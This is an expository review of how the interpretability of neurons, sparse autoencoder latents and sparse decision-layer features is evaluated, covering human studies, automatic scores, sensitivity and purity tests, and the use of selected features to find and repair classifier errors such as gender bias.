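The simplest way to compare features is to ask people how understandable each one is. Marks and colleagues asked raters to score neurons and SAE latents from the language model Pythia-70M on a scale of 0 to 100. For each unit, the raters saw the words that activated it most strongly, example passages with the active words shaded, and the words whose probabilities changed most when the researchers removed it. The raters also wrote a description of each unit.

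| Units | Neurons | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| The 30 most important for verb agreement | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| The 30 most important for identifying a profession from a biography | 36.0 | 81.5 |

Latents scored higher than neurons in all three groups, and the latents that mattered most for a task scored higher than random ones. That is encouraging for short explanations, which name the most important features. Random latents received only middling scores, so a whole dictionary may be much harder to understand than the examples researchers choose to present.

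The raters came from a Slack channel for machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, and Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this affected the results. They also noticed that raters often described a latent by its subject matter, such as "text about politics", and overlooked its grammatical role, such as responding to plural nouns. This is a serious problem for verb agreement, which depends on grammatical number. A rater could misunderstand what a latent did and still give it a high score, and the score would not show the mistake.

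### Recognising what activates a feature

A test with a right answer avoids this problem. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) showed participants nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine contrasting images. Participants then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

They compared 80 neurons from each of two image networks with directions from learned dictionaries. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most and used CRAFT, the factorisation method from the concept deletion tests, to split the layer's activations into ten directions. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest across those images. They recruited 481 people, and about 130 successfully completed each of three experiments.

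| Experiment | Neurons | Dictionary directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original task | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, contrasting images from similar categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, contrasting images from similar categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The original task shares a flaw with earlier studies. If a neuron responds to fish scales, the images that activate it will mostly show fish, while the contrasting images may show dogs. A participant can then choose the new image with a fish without noticing the scales. In the later experiments, Colin and colleagues therefore took the contrasting images from the same or related categories. With this change, the advantage of the dictionary directions on the ResNet-50 grew from 4.7 to 8.9 points. They found that people could still solve some trials by category, so the correction was only partly successful.

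They also estimated how strongly each unit influenced the network's output. The dictionary directions mattered at least as much as the neurons, so irrelevance to the decision does not explain why they were easier to recognise. In both networks, people recognised dictionary directions more accurately in deeper layers, but the same trend for neurons was not statistically reliable. This suggests that a dictionary may help most near the decision layer.

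Comparing one neuron with one direction favours the direction. If a neuron responds to both wheels and faces, a direction that captures only the wheels will be easier to recognise but will describe only part of what the neuron does. A complete explanation would need another direction for the faces, so making each item clearer might make the explanation longer. The directions come from small dictionaries fitted to the images that activate a single neuron, so the results may not apply to an SAE trained on a whole layer.

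Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, used a similar test on SAEs for a small language model, SmolLM2. A judge sees five short passages with some words highlighted. Four of them activate the same latent, and the judge has to find the one that doesn't, without having to describe what the other four share. For example, "2000 kg of steel" and "10 tons of wheat" both activate a latent for units of measurement, while a passage about walking a dog does not.

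Human judges found the intruder 64% of the time over 105 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. When the passages came from the top tenth of a latent's activations, the average rose to 78%. Explanations that show only the strongest examples can therefore make a latent look clearer than it usually is. The human judges were Paulo and Belrose themselves, who know far more about SAEs than most readers. There are also no human scores for neurons to compare with these results.

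These recognition tests measure readability rather than faithfulness, because the right answer depends on when a feature is active and not on what the model decides.

### Replacing human judges

A dictionary has thousands or millions of latents, too many for people to judge, so researchers usually rely on language models. Paulo and Belrose checked how well several automatic scores correlated with their own results on the intruder test. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement about which latents are easier.

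| Automatic score | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Similarity between passages, from a small text-embedding model | 0.78 |
| Judging whether the highlighted words activate the latent, from a description | 0.77 |
| Finding the intruder | 0.75 |
| Judging whether a passage activates the latent, from a description | 0.48 |

The last method accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the human scores, so it is a poor guide to which latents people can recognise. A latent with a clear pattern may score low because its description is bad. The correlation with human scores also depends on the language model. On a smaller set of latents, it was 0.83 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.52 for the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The two human judges agreed with each other at 0.87, but this figure comes from only 40 latents with three to five trials each.

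There is less evidence for image networks. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues adapted a popular automatic score to images in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (September 2026). They divide each image into 16 patches and have one model describe every patch in words. A language model uses these descriptions and a latent's activations to propose what the latent responds to. It then predicts the latent's activations on new patches from that proposal, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values.

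In their user study, people did the same task by looking at the images directly. They saw five images with each patch's activation marked as low, medium or high, wrote down what the latent seemed to respond to, and then marked the patches of ten new images. The study covered two latents, one for tree branches and one for water, and took 25 minutes on average. The language model scored 0.66 and 0.88 on the two latents, while people averaged 0.51 and 0.63.

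Across 14 images, the correlation between the model's scores and the human scores was 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87, so the automatic score might follow human judgement closely or hardly at all. Chiaburu and colleagues also removed five of the original 21 participants, whose descriptions of what the latents responded to were missing or very vague. Excluding them may make the latents look easier to interpret than they are.

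The two latents were also among the most active and had unusually clear meanings. Across 200 latents from the same SAE, the automatic score averaged only 0.35, although it was measured on a finer activation scale. The study is therefore weak evidence about how well people understand a typical latent.

Results from Chiaburu and colleagues are evidence against relying on a single automatic measure. The team computed several measures for 27 combinations of sparse autoencoder (SAE) design, image network and data set. Every SAE explained at least 89% of the variance in the activations, but the average score for predicting activations from a description ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. That score also did not correlate strongly with any other measure, including one designed to test whether each latent responds to similar images.

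### How many features people can use

A list of features can be too long to use even if every feature is easy to recognise. Concept-based methods sometimes explain a model with hundreds or thousands of named concepts. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses studies with people to set an upper limit of 32 concepts or fewer, beyond which explanations become much less useful in practice.

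The ordinary sparse ImageNet layer, with 20 to 30 features per class, is just within this limit. The robust one from the simulation study has 39, which is over the limit and may be another reason to show people only five features at a time. A dense layer is far over it. But the limit applies to named concepts, and people may manage fewer features when they have to work out what each one means from pictures.

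*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) found problems with much shorter lists. In four experiments with 3,800 participants, people estimated apartment prices in New York with help from a linear model. The model used either eight inputs or only two, floor area and number of bathrooms. Some participants saw the model's weights, while for others it was a black box. Everyone saw the same predictions and all eight facts about each apartment, so only the presentation differed.

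After practicing on ten apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for new ones. Those who saw the weights of the two-input model made the smallest errors, and those who saw all eight weights made the largest, even compared with people who saw no weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues decided to compare the eight-weight and no-weight groups only after looking at the data, but they got the same result when they repeated the experiment with lower apartment prices.

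This supports short explanations and shows that a complete and exact explanation can be worse than none at helping people predict a model's output. People without the weights could still learn from the practice examples, while those with eight weights may have been distracted by a sum too long to do in their heads. The effect may differ for deep features in images, because people can compare pictures by eye without arithmetic.

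### Catching errors

Being able to predict the model's prices did not help people notice its mistakes. Both versions of the apartment model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model's price was much too high. A participant who understood the problem should have estimated a much lower price.

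People who could see the model's weights corrected the price less than those who couldn't, even though the weight causing the error was visible. This happened in both the original experiment and the repeat with lower prices. The explanation was perfectly faithful, since it showed the model's entire calculation. But it listed only what the model used, and the error came from something the model left out, the relation between bathrooms and bedrooms, which people had to notice for themselves.

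This probably happened because the weights drew people's attention away from the apartment. In a later experiment, the difference between people with and without the weights almost disappeared among participants who saw a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual. People who saw the weights also corrected the model better in an experiment where they estimated every price themselves before seeing the model. Both changes made people look at the apartment itself without shortening the explanation.

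The simplest explanation also didn't help people decide when to rely on the model. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have made better predictions by following it. But people who saw the two weights stayed no closer to the model's predictions than people who saw a black-box model with eight inputs. In the original experiment, those who saw the weights reported slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

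There is therefore good evidence that sparse explanations help people with prediction and moderate evidence that they help with recognition, but no sign in these experiments that they help people catch errors. The apartment model had only a few inputs with obvious meanings, and a list of deep features could work differently, for example by showing that a network had relied on the background. Wong and colleagues found that people could often recognise the feature behind a misclassification, but the researchers had already found the error and picked out the feature.

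## Checking what each selected feature stands for

In the fox network, the feature called "reddish coat" supplies the largest part of the margin. Suppose it responds instead to fallen leaves, which surround most of the foxes in the training photographs. The contributions would still add up to the same logits, and removing the feature would still cut the margin by 3.0. Ablation measures how much a feature matters to a decision but doesn't show whether its name is accurate, so the name needs a separate test.

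A person or a language model usually names a feature based on the inputs that activate it most strongly. Researchers can then check whether the feature activates on new examples that fit the name (sensitivity), whether it activates only on such examples (purity), and whether changing it has the effect the name implies. For a feature in the last layer, the decision weights already give its effect on every class, so sensitivity and purity matter most. For features in earlier layers, researchers also have to test the effect.

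### Four scores for one description

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) scores descriptions of language-model features in four ways. A second language model writes test texts and judges whether natural texts express the described concept.

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Clarity | Whether texts written from the description activate the feature more than random natural texts do |
| Responsiveness | Whether natural texts that express the concept activate it more than those that don't |
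| Purity | Whether the strongest activations fall only on texts that express the concept |
| Faithfulness | Whether changing the feature makes the model write about the concept |

The formulas are:

- clarity and responsiveness = |2 × (share of pairs in which the text with the concept has the higher activation) − 1|
- purity = Σ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) × pⱼ
- faithfulness = max(R_max − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

To measure purity, one lowers a threshold step by step through the feature's activations. At each step j, pⱼ is the share of texts above the threshold that express the concept, and rⱼ is the share of all texts expressing the concept that are above the threshold. To measure faithfulness, one uses R₀, the share of the model's continuations that express the concept when the feature is set to zero, and R_max, the highest share at any of several other settings.

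Responsiveness and purity use the same texts but can differ widely. Suppose 10 of 1,000 texts express the concept, and 10 unrelated texts activate the feature more strongly than they do. Each concept text still activates the feature more strongly than 980 of the 990 other texts, so responsiveness is 0.98. Purity is only 0.33, because the 10 texts that activate the feature most strongly are all unrelated to the concept.

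One feature responds to the phrase "under someone's belt", but its description was only "belt". Texts written from that description didn't activate the feature, so its clarity was low, although its responsiveness and purity were high. Another feature responded strongly to the word "each" but also to many unrelated words, which lowered its clarity and purity.

Low purity can mean that the description is too narrow or that the feature mixes several things. A feature that responds to both wheels and faces would score badly if described as "wheels" and well if described as "wheels or faces". Puri and colleagues consider the second description good, but someone reading it in a short explanation wouldn't know which of the two was in the image.

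The faithfulness score measures something narrower than faithfulness in the usual sense. Strengthening a feature for plural subjects should change "is" to "are", but it might not make the model write about plurals, so a correct description could score near zero.

Puri and colleagues also examined published descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The model that wrote them had been trained to do well on simulation, a test in which a language model predicts activations from the description. Many descriptions had high simulation scores but low purity. The 10% with the best simulation scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the whole sample, and worse purity. This is a good reason not to rely on simulation alone. In their experiments, SAE latents were also harder to describe well than neurons.

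The scores depend on the evaluator. GPT-4o mini, which Puri and colleagues used for most of the work, agreed with the stronger GPT-4o on 93.4% of the texts that GPT-4o judged free of the concept and 79.3% of those it judged to clearly express it. Texts without the concept were about 12 times as common, so if GPT-4o mini put the other 6.6% of them in the concept group, that group would contain nearly as many wrong texts as right ones. The actual number of wrong texts is probably lower, because GPT-4o mini can also rate a text as partly expressing the concept, and the method discards those texts.

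### Features that miss examples

A description may fit every input that activates a feature and still fail to predict when the feature activates. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, test for this without writing a description at all:

1. Collect 15 short passages that activate the latent.
2. Show them to a language model and ask for ten new passages of the same kind.
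3. Run the new passages through the network and the SAE.
4. Count the share that activate the latent.

Leaving out the description removes one source of error. In early trials, adding an automatically generated description made the new passages less likely to activate the latent, apparently because such descriptions are often too general.

Tian and colleagues applied the method to an SAE with about a million latents, trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on an automatic test of interpretability, 82 activated on at most half the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. With ten passages per latent, these fractions are rough estimates, but a reliable latent would be unlikely to activate on two or fewer by chance.

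To check whether the new passages were just bad imitations, people compared passages with a latent's real examples without knowing where the passages came from. They rated 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. Only one of the 62 failed passages seemed unrelated.

Feature absorption is one known cause of a latent staying inactive on text about its concept. A latent for mathematics may stay at zero on a passage about algebra because a more specific algebra latent is active instead, so the SAE uses one latent rather than two. A reader who sees no "mathematics" in the explanation could wrongly conclude that the network had not recognised any mathematics. Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries got larger in all seven kinds of SAE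 they tried.

Their figures leave out many latents. At a width of one million, 79% were excluded because they activated too rarely to supply 15 examples or no longer activated on shortened passages. The remaining latents may be simpler than average, so the share of unreliable latents in the whole dictionary could be higher than reported.

### Changing one attribute at a time

People have already labelled some image data sets with attributes such as "striped belly". Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, use these labels in place of written descriptions. They count a latent as on whenever its activation is above zero, then look for the latents that best match each attribute.

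Several latents may share one attribute, so their method builds a group of latents step by step. It picks the latent that best matches the attribute, sets aside the images that latent covers, picks the best match for the rest, and continues until another latent no longer helps. It measures the match with the F₁ score, which combines the share of activations that are correct with the share of labelled images found. Suppose 100 birds have striped bellies. A latent that is on for 60 of them and for no other birds has an F₁ of 0.75. If a second latent is on for 35 of the remaining 40 and for 5 birds without stripes, the pair scores 0.95.

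A match may still be accidental. If most striped birds in the data live among reeds, a latent for reeds would match "striped belly" quite well. Klotz and colleagues therefore made pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one. Going from plain to striped, at least one latent in the "striped belly" group should switch on, and the "plain belly" group should switch off. Their TAPAScore measures how consistently this happens.

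Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to respond less well to the changed images, and medium-sized ones gave the best balance. A larger dictionary has more latents that could match a label by chance, so Klotz and colleagues also subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. Of the measures they compared, only their matching score and the TAPAScore reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. But both cover only labelled attributes, so a latent that represents something real but unlabelled gets no credit.

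These image pairs test what switches a latent on, but not what it does next. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, criticise ordinary descriptions for leaving this out. They multiply a latent's direction by the language model's output weights to find the words it should make more likely, then set the latent to zero and measure how much the top word's logit changes. In 88% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model and layer, the logit changed more than when they removed another latent of matched size that was active at the same place. This test is fairly easy to pass, because the other latent had no particular link to that word.

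Liu and Deng found that only about a quarter of the latents in two Gemma 2 models pointed to a coherent set of output words, though the exact share depends on their thresholds. Some of the other latents may affect which earlier words the next layer attends to, which a list of output words would not describe.

### Why features in a sparse layer mix unrelated things

A sparse decision layer can itself cause features to mix meanings. QPM selects 50 features and gives each class five of them. On ImageNet, this makes 5,000 connections between features and classes, so each feature serves 100 classes on average. Few concepts are equally important to 100 classes. *MonoQPM* explains that during retraining, a feature only has to be high whenever an image belongs to one of its classes. It can therefore act as a logical "or", detecting a beak for some classes and a headlight for others.

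Researchers often attribute such polysemantic features to superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction across many units. According to Norrenbrock and colleagues, QPM's final features can't encode concepts this way, because each class adds up its five features with equal weight. Features can therefore be polysemantic without superposition.

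MonoQPM splits each feature of a finished QPM without retraining it:

1. Take the correctly classified training images from the classes that use the feature.
2. For each channel in the earlier layers, record the share of positions in the image where it is active.
3. Compress these numbers to one per image, along the direction that best separates the classes.
4. Fit one, two, three or more bell curves to the resulting values and choose the best number of curves.
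5. Treat each curve as a concept, and assign every class to the concepts that its images mostly fall under.

Step 4 chooses the number of curves, m, that gives the lowest Bayesian information criterion, (3m − 1) × ln n − 2 × ln L. Here n is the number of images and L is how probable the fitted curves make the data. Each extra curve adds three numbers to fit (a centre, a width and a share of the images). With 500 images, a second curve must therefore raise 2 × ln L by more than 18.6 to lower the criterion.

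This procedure can find too many concepts. Step 3 finds the direction that best separates the classes, so some separation is likely even when the classes share a concept, and two bell curves may fit a single lopsided cluster better than one curve does. It is therefore useful to test the procedure on data where the answer is known. Norrenbrock and colleagues merged 200 bird species and 196 car models into one data set, CUBCars. Birds and cars should have no concept in common apart from colour, so any feature used for both almost certainly has at least two meanings.

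Many QPM features served both birds and cars. MonoQPM separated the two perfectly in all three network types in the main comparison, without information about which data set each class came from. A simpler method, which groups classes by the similarity of their weights in the original dense layer, scored between 0.80 and 0.93 (1 is perfect) when it made an average of two groups per feature.

Birds and cars are easy to tell apart, however. Norrenbrock and colleagues also tested birds alone, using human-labelled attributes to compare the classes within each concept. The average similarity between classes rose only from 0.64 to 0.70 with a ResNet-50, and the simpler method reached 0.73 with three groups per feature. The perfect score on CUBCars is strong evidence that MonoQPM can find obvious mixtures, but much weaker evidence that its finer divisions are right.

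### What smaller prediction sets show

Norrenbrock and colleagues also wanted a test that didn't depend on human concepts, since a network may divide the world differently from people. They used conformal prediction, which returns a set of classes instead of a single class. Held-out images determine how large the sets must be to include the correct class at a chosen rate, called the coverage. At equal coverage, smaller sets are more useful.

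A mixed feature makes prediction sets larger. If it detects a beak, it also raises the logits of all the car classes that use it, and each gains only a little probability. One common method, adaptive prediction sets, adds classes from the most probable down until their total probability reaches a threshold. When many unlikely classes each hold a little probability, the method has to include more classes to reach the threshold. After the feature is split, detecting a beak no longer raises the car logits. On ImageNet, MonoQPM reached 88% coverage with sets 66% as large as QPM's.

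The improvement depends on how the sets are built. Observed fuzziness, measured across all coverage levels (lower is better), fell from 20.46 to 16.45 for adaptive sets, but only from 9.73 to 9.33 for sets that use a cut-off on each class's own probability. The simpler grouping also lowered the adaptive figure, to 17.03, so most of that gain doesn't require MonoQPM's particular concepts. The smaller sets show that QPM's features had been raising the wrong classes, but they are weaker evidence about whether each new concept is correct.

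MonoQPM's explanation of a single image is also somewhat circular. To leave the top prediction unchanged, it selects which of a feature's concepts is present based on which of the feature's classes has the highest logit. If a QPM misclassified a car as a gull, MonoQPM would therefore report the gull's concept. Identifying the concept from the model's internal activations for the image would be a better check.

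Splitting features into concepts also makes the whole model longer to describe. MonoQPM found an average of 4.93 concepts per feature on ImageNet, so 50 features become about 250 concepts.

### Whether extreme sparsity destroys readable features

Roy, Misra and Singh (2026) report in *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification* that extreme sparsity makes interpretability collapse. They trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on two sets of simple computer-generated pictures and gradually reduced the number of latents active per picture from 500 to 50. By the end, 34.4% of the latents were dead (active on less than 0.1% of pictures) on one set and 62.7% on the other. With an L1 penalty instead of a fixed number of active latents, the figures were 41.7% and 90.6%.

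A dead latent is unused, which is different from being hard to understand. On the more complex pictures, which vary in only six ways (such as shape and wall colour), the number of latents specialised in a single one of these fell from 905 to 328. But the number of live latents fell by nearly the same proportion, so the share of live latents that were specialised only fell from about 11.6% to 10.7%. For the simpler pictures, the paper gives conflicting counts of specialised latents when 50 latents are active, with 1,188 in one table and 328 in another.

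Roy and colleagues limited how many latents could be active, whereas a sparse decision layer limits how many features each class uses. Their result is therefore poor evidence against such layers. *MonoQPM* is more relevant because it varies both the number of features in a QPM and the number per class. It generally found more concepts per feature when each feature served more classes, which suggests the risk comes from spreading a few features over many classes. A layer that gives each class five features from a pool of 2,048 would put much less pressure on each feature to represent several concepts.

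### Whether neurons need replacing at all

Researchers use sparse dictionaries because some neurons seem to have no single meaning. Anthropic (2023) cited one in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. If superposition produces such neurons, researchers can't recover the concepts one neuron at a time and have to learn a dictionary of directions instead. Anthropic later scaled the approach up to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

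Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disagrees, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had misread the early examples. A "neuron pole" is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron with one meaning when positive and another when negative counts as two clean poles. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggested that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs, while 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

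In this account, many neurons that seem to mix unrelated meanings started with one meaning and gained others from it during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call these unrelated. Cammarata admits that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing. By *FADE*'s standards, such a neuron would have low purity under the description "iy", even though its history explains the mixture.

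Cammarata's evidence from image networks is closer to the deep features of a classifier. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after architectural improvements, with the same network size and training data. This is encouraging for new networks, but the old network's features remain hard to interpret. Cammarata also found that neurons in smaller networks represent broader concepts instead of unrelated ones. The bird-and-car features in QPM are an exception, probably because QPM fixes which classes share a feature before the final training.

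*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape found in both cats and cars. Images of V shapes that belong to neither can test this. The summary also quotes two sceptics: Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who says researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models.

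*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, provides more systematic evidence. The researchers had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model. From a description, a judge could tell texts that activate the neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy. This is weak evidence of purity because random texts are easy to rule out. Passages about Utah, for example, would be a harder test of the description "Colorado". In a stricter test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. They concede that some neurons are polysemantic.

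Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, look at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the word "John", which its automatic description doesn't mention, although it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a share of cases, not of neurons, and a neuron can still respond to very different inputs. Someone explaining a decision therefore still needs to look at the inputs, because "this neuron adds John" doesn't explain what in the text activated it.

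In *Part 2* of the same work, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons based on their descriptions and outputs, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Explanations could be long even if neurons were readable. Tigges and colleagues found that setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counted the neurons that each of 23 open models had to keep to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. Within a family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 for each token (a word or part of a word), and the largest about 286,000. Arora and colleagues needed only on the order of a hundred neurons to explain verb agreement,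 but explaining one behaviour is much less demanding than preserving everything a model predicts. Even if 90% of those 286,000 neurons had one clear meaning each, a reader would still depend on a method for selecting the few that decided a particular answer.

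## Using selected features to find a network's errors

People often want an explanation to find out where a network will fail. Usefulness is therefore a separate test from faithfulness and readability. A list of features passes if it leads to a correct prediction about the network's errors or to a repair that works. If the features come from a sparse decision layer, researchers also have to check the prediction on the original network.

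### Predicting failures from a sparse layer

Wong and colleagues looked for bias in two classifiers of toxic comments, both based on the language model BERT. Toxic-BERT treats mentions of religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity, and its successor, Debiased-BERT, was meant to avoid this. To see what each deep feature responded to, the researchers used LIME, which estimates how much each word in a sentence raises or lowers the feature's activation. They averaged the estimates for each word over many sentences and displayed the words with the strongest effects in a word cloud.

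In Toxic-BERT's sparse layer, identity words made up 27% of the word clouds for features that detect toxicity. They made up only 7.5% for the ten largest weights in the dense layer, where a reader could easily have missed the bias. In Debiased-BERT's sparse layer, identity words no longer appeared as evidence of toxicity, but they made up 43% of the word clouds for features that count against toxicity. This suggested a new kind of error, in which mentioning a religion makes a toxic comment look harmless.

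To test this, Wong and colleagues added the word "christianity" to toxic comments that the sparse model had classified correctly. The sparse model then classified 74.4% of them as non-toxic, and the original network did the same for 62.2%. The original network therefore largely had the weakness found in the sparse layer.

The size of the effect is less certain. The original network may have classified some of the comments as non-toxic before the change, so the 62.2% may include comments whose classification did not change. The three published examples had scores of 0.51 or 0.52 before the change, just above the threshold of 0.5, and fell by only 0.03 to 0.06. Adding a neutral word such as "Tuesday" to the same comments would show how much of the effect came from the mention of religion.

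Wong and colleagues also used the word clouds to reverse a classifier's predictions on film reviews. They picked a feature that supported the prediction, found a word in the sentence that contributed to that feature, and replaced it with a random word that pushed the feature the other way. In one sentence, replacing "likable" with "irritating" lowered the score for positive sentiment from 0.73 to 0.34. Such swaps changed the sparse model's prediction 73.1% of the time and the dense model's 52.2% of the time.

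This experiment shows that features from the sparse layer more often lead to words that matter to that layer's decision. It doesn't reveal errors, because a network should usually change its verdict after such a swap. The dense layer's features mixed positive and negative words more, and a randomly chosen one may have had little weight. Each layer was tested only on swaps found with its own features, so the result doesn't show whether swaps found with the sparse layer would also change the original network's verdict.

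Wong and colleagues edited photographs to add patterns that workers had identified as part of a class's surroundings. Adding a chain-link fence made the sparse model predict "ballplayer", and adding water made it predict "snorkel". Such edits changed the sparse model's predictions consistently, but changed the dense model's only in some cases.

The sparse layer also gave some indication of which classes the sparse model would confuse. The model tended to confuse two classes more often when they shared more features, as with piers and suspension bridges.

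### Errors that depend on one feature

For each image that the sparse model misclassified, Wong and colleagues scored every feature as follows:

score = (weight for the predicted class − weight for the correct class) × feature value

The feature with the highest score did the most to put the wrong class ahead of the correct one. Setting that one feature to zero corrected over 30% of the sparse model's ImageNet errors. For the robust network used in a study with people, it corrected 26% of the errors, or 5,673 images.

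The result shows how many of the sparse model's errors depend on a single feature, but it is not a repair rate. Suppose the fox network gives a reddish wolf a fox logit of 5.0 and a wolf logit of 3.5, and the coat feature contributes 2.0 to fox and −1.0 to wolf. Setting the coat feature to zero gives 3.0 for fox and 4.5 for wolf, which corrects the error. But doing the same for every photograph would misclassify any equally red fox whose fox logit had exceeded its wolf logit by less than 3. Choosing the feature also requires knowing the correct class. Without a matching figure for the dense layer, the result can't show that sparsity makes errors that depend on a single feature more common.

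Wong and colleagues then tested whether people could see what had triggered the feature. They showed workers a misclassified image and synthetic images of two features, without naming any classes. One feature was the strongest evidence for the correct class, and the other was either the feature responsible for the error or a random one.

| Second feature | Workers saw its pattern in the image | Workers thought it the better match |
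|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the error | 70.70% | 60.12% |
| Random | 16.63% | 10.58% |

These errors therefore usually had a visible trigger. But a random feature may hardly be active on the image, while the feature responsible for an error has to be active to have an effect, which makes the comparison easy. A better control would be a feature that is equally active but irrelevant to the decision, because it would test whether people can recognise the cause of an error or only what is in the picture.

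Someone looking for errors also has to decide which features to inspect. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) present a tool for this in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. It ranks SAE latents by how often a classifier is wrong on the texts that activate them. They tried it on a news classifier with 6,144 latents, which is so many that some will have high error rates by chance. If the classifier were wrong 10% of the time and every latent were active on just three unrelated texts, about six latents would have an error rate of 100%.

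Five PhD students who tried the tool found the rankings helpful, but they sometimes couldn't tell whether the classifier or the supposedly correct label was wrong, because the tool showed only part of each text. The study didn't test whether the latents they found could predict errors on new texts.

### Removing features that a person judges irrelevant

Marks and colleagues went further and tried to repair a biased classifier. Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

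1. Find the SAE latents that most affect the classifier's accuracy, using the circuit discovery method described earlier.
2. Have a person inspect each latent and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the final linear classifier on the same data.

Marks and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that uses Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The classifier's circuit contained 67 latents, and Marks and colleagues judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women.

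In the table, "profession" is the percentage of correct answers, "gender" is how often the answers match the person's gender (ideally 50%), and "worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups. In two of the comparisons, Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to find the 55 neurons or latents that most affected the gender signal. Concept bottleneck probing classifies each text by how closely its representation matches a set of concepts.

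| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| Remove 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Remove 55 latents chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

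Without retraining, SHIFT changes none of the classifier's weights, so the improvement from 61.9% to 88.5% is good evidence that the original classifier relied on the removed latents. Retraining produces a new final classifier, so the further gain shows how well a classifier can perform with the remaining information.

Marks and colleagues gave up on applying SHIFT to neurons because they could understand almost none of them. Even with the advantage of balanced data, removing neurons worked much worse, because the neurons that carried information about gender also carried information about profession. However, the neurons they used were the mixed outputs of each block, and Arora and colleagues found that the activations before the mixing give much smaller circuits in Gemma-2-2B too. A version of SHIFT that used those activations might do considerably better.

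### Simpler repairs for the same bias

The biography task may be too easy to show that SAEs are needed. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that ten of the 55 latents come from the embedding layer, which represents individual words before the model has processed their context. Removing only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% for the worst group, compared with 84% and 58.5% when only the other 45 were removed.

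An even simpler repair, which needs no SAE, is to delete pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies and train an ordinary linear classifier on the model's first layer. This gave 93.7% accuracy, with 89.2% for the worst group, which is about as good as SHIFT with retraining. The same approach gave only 86.5% on layer 4, which Marks and colleagues used.

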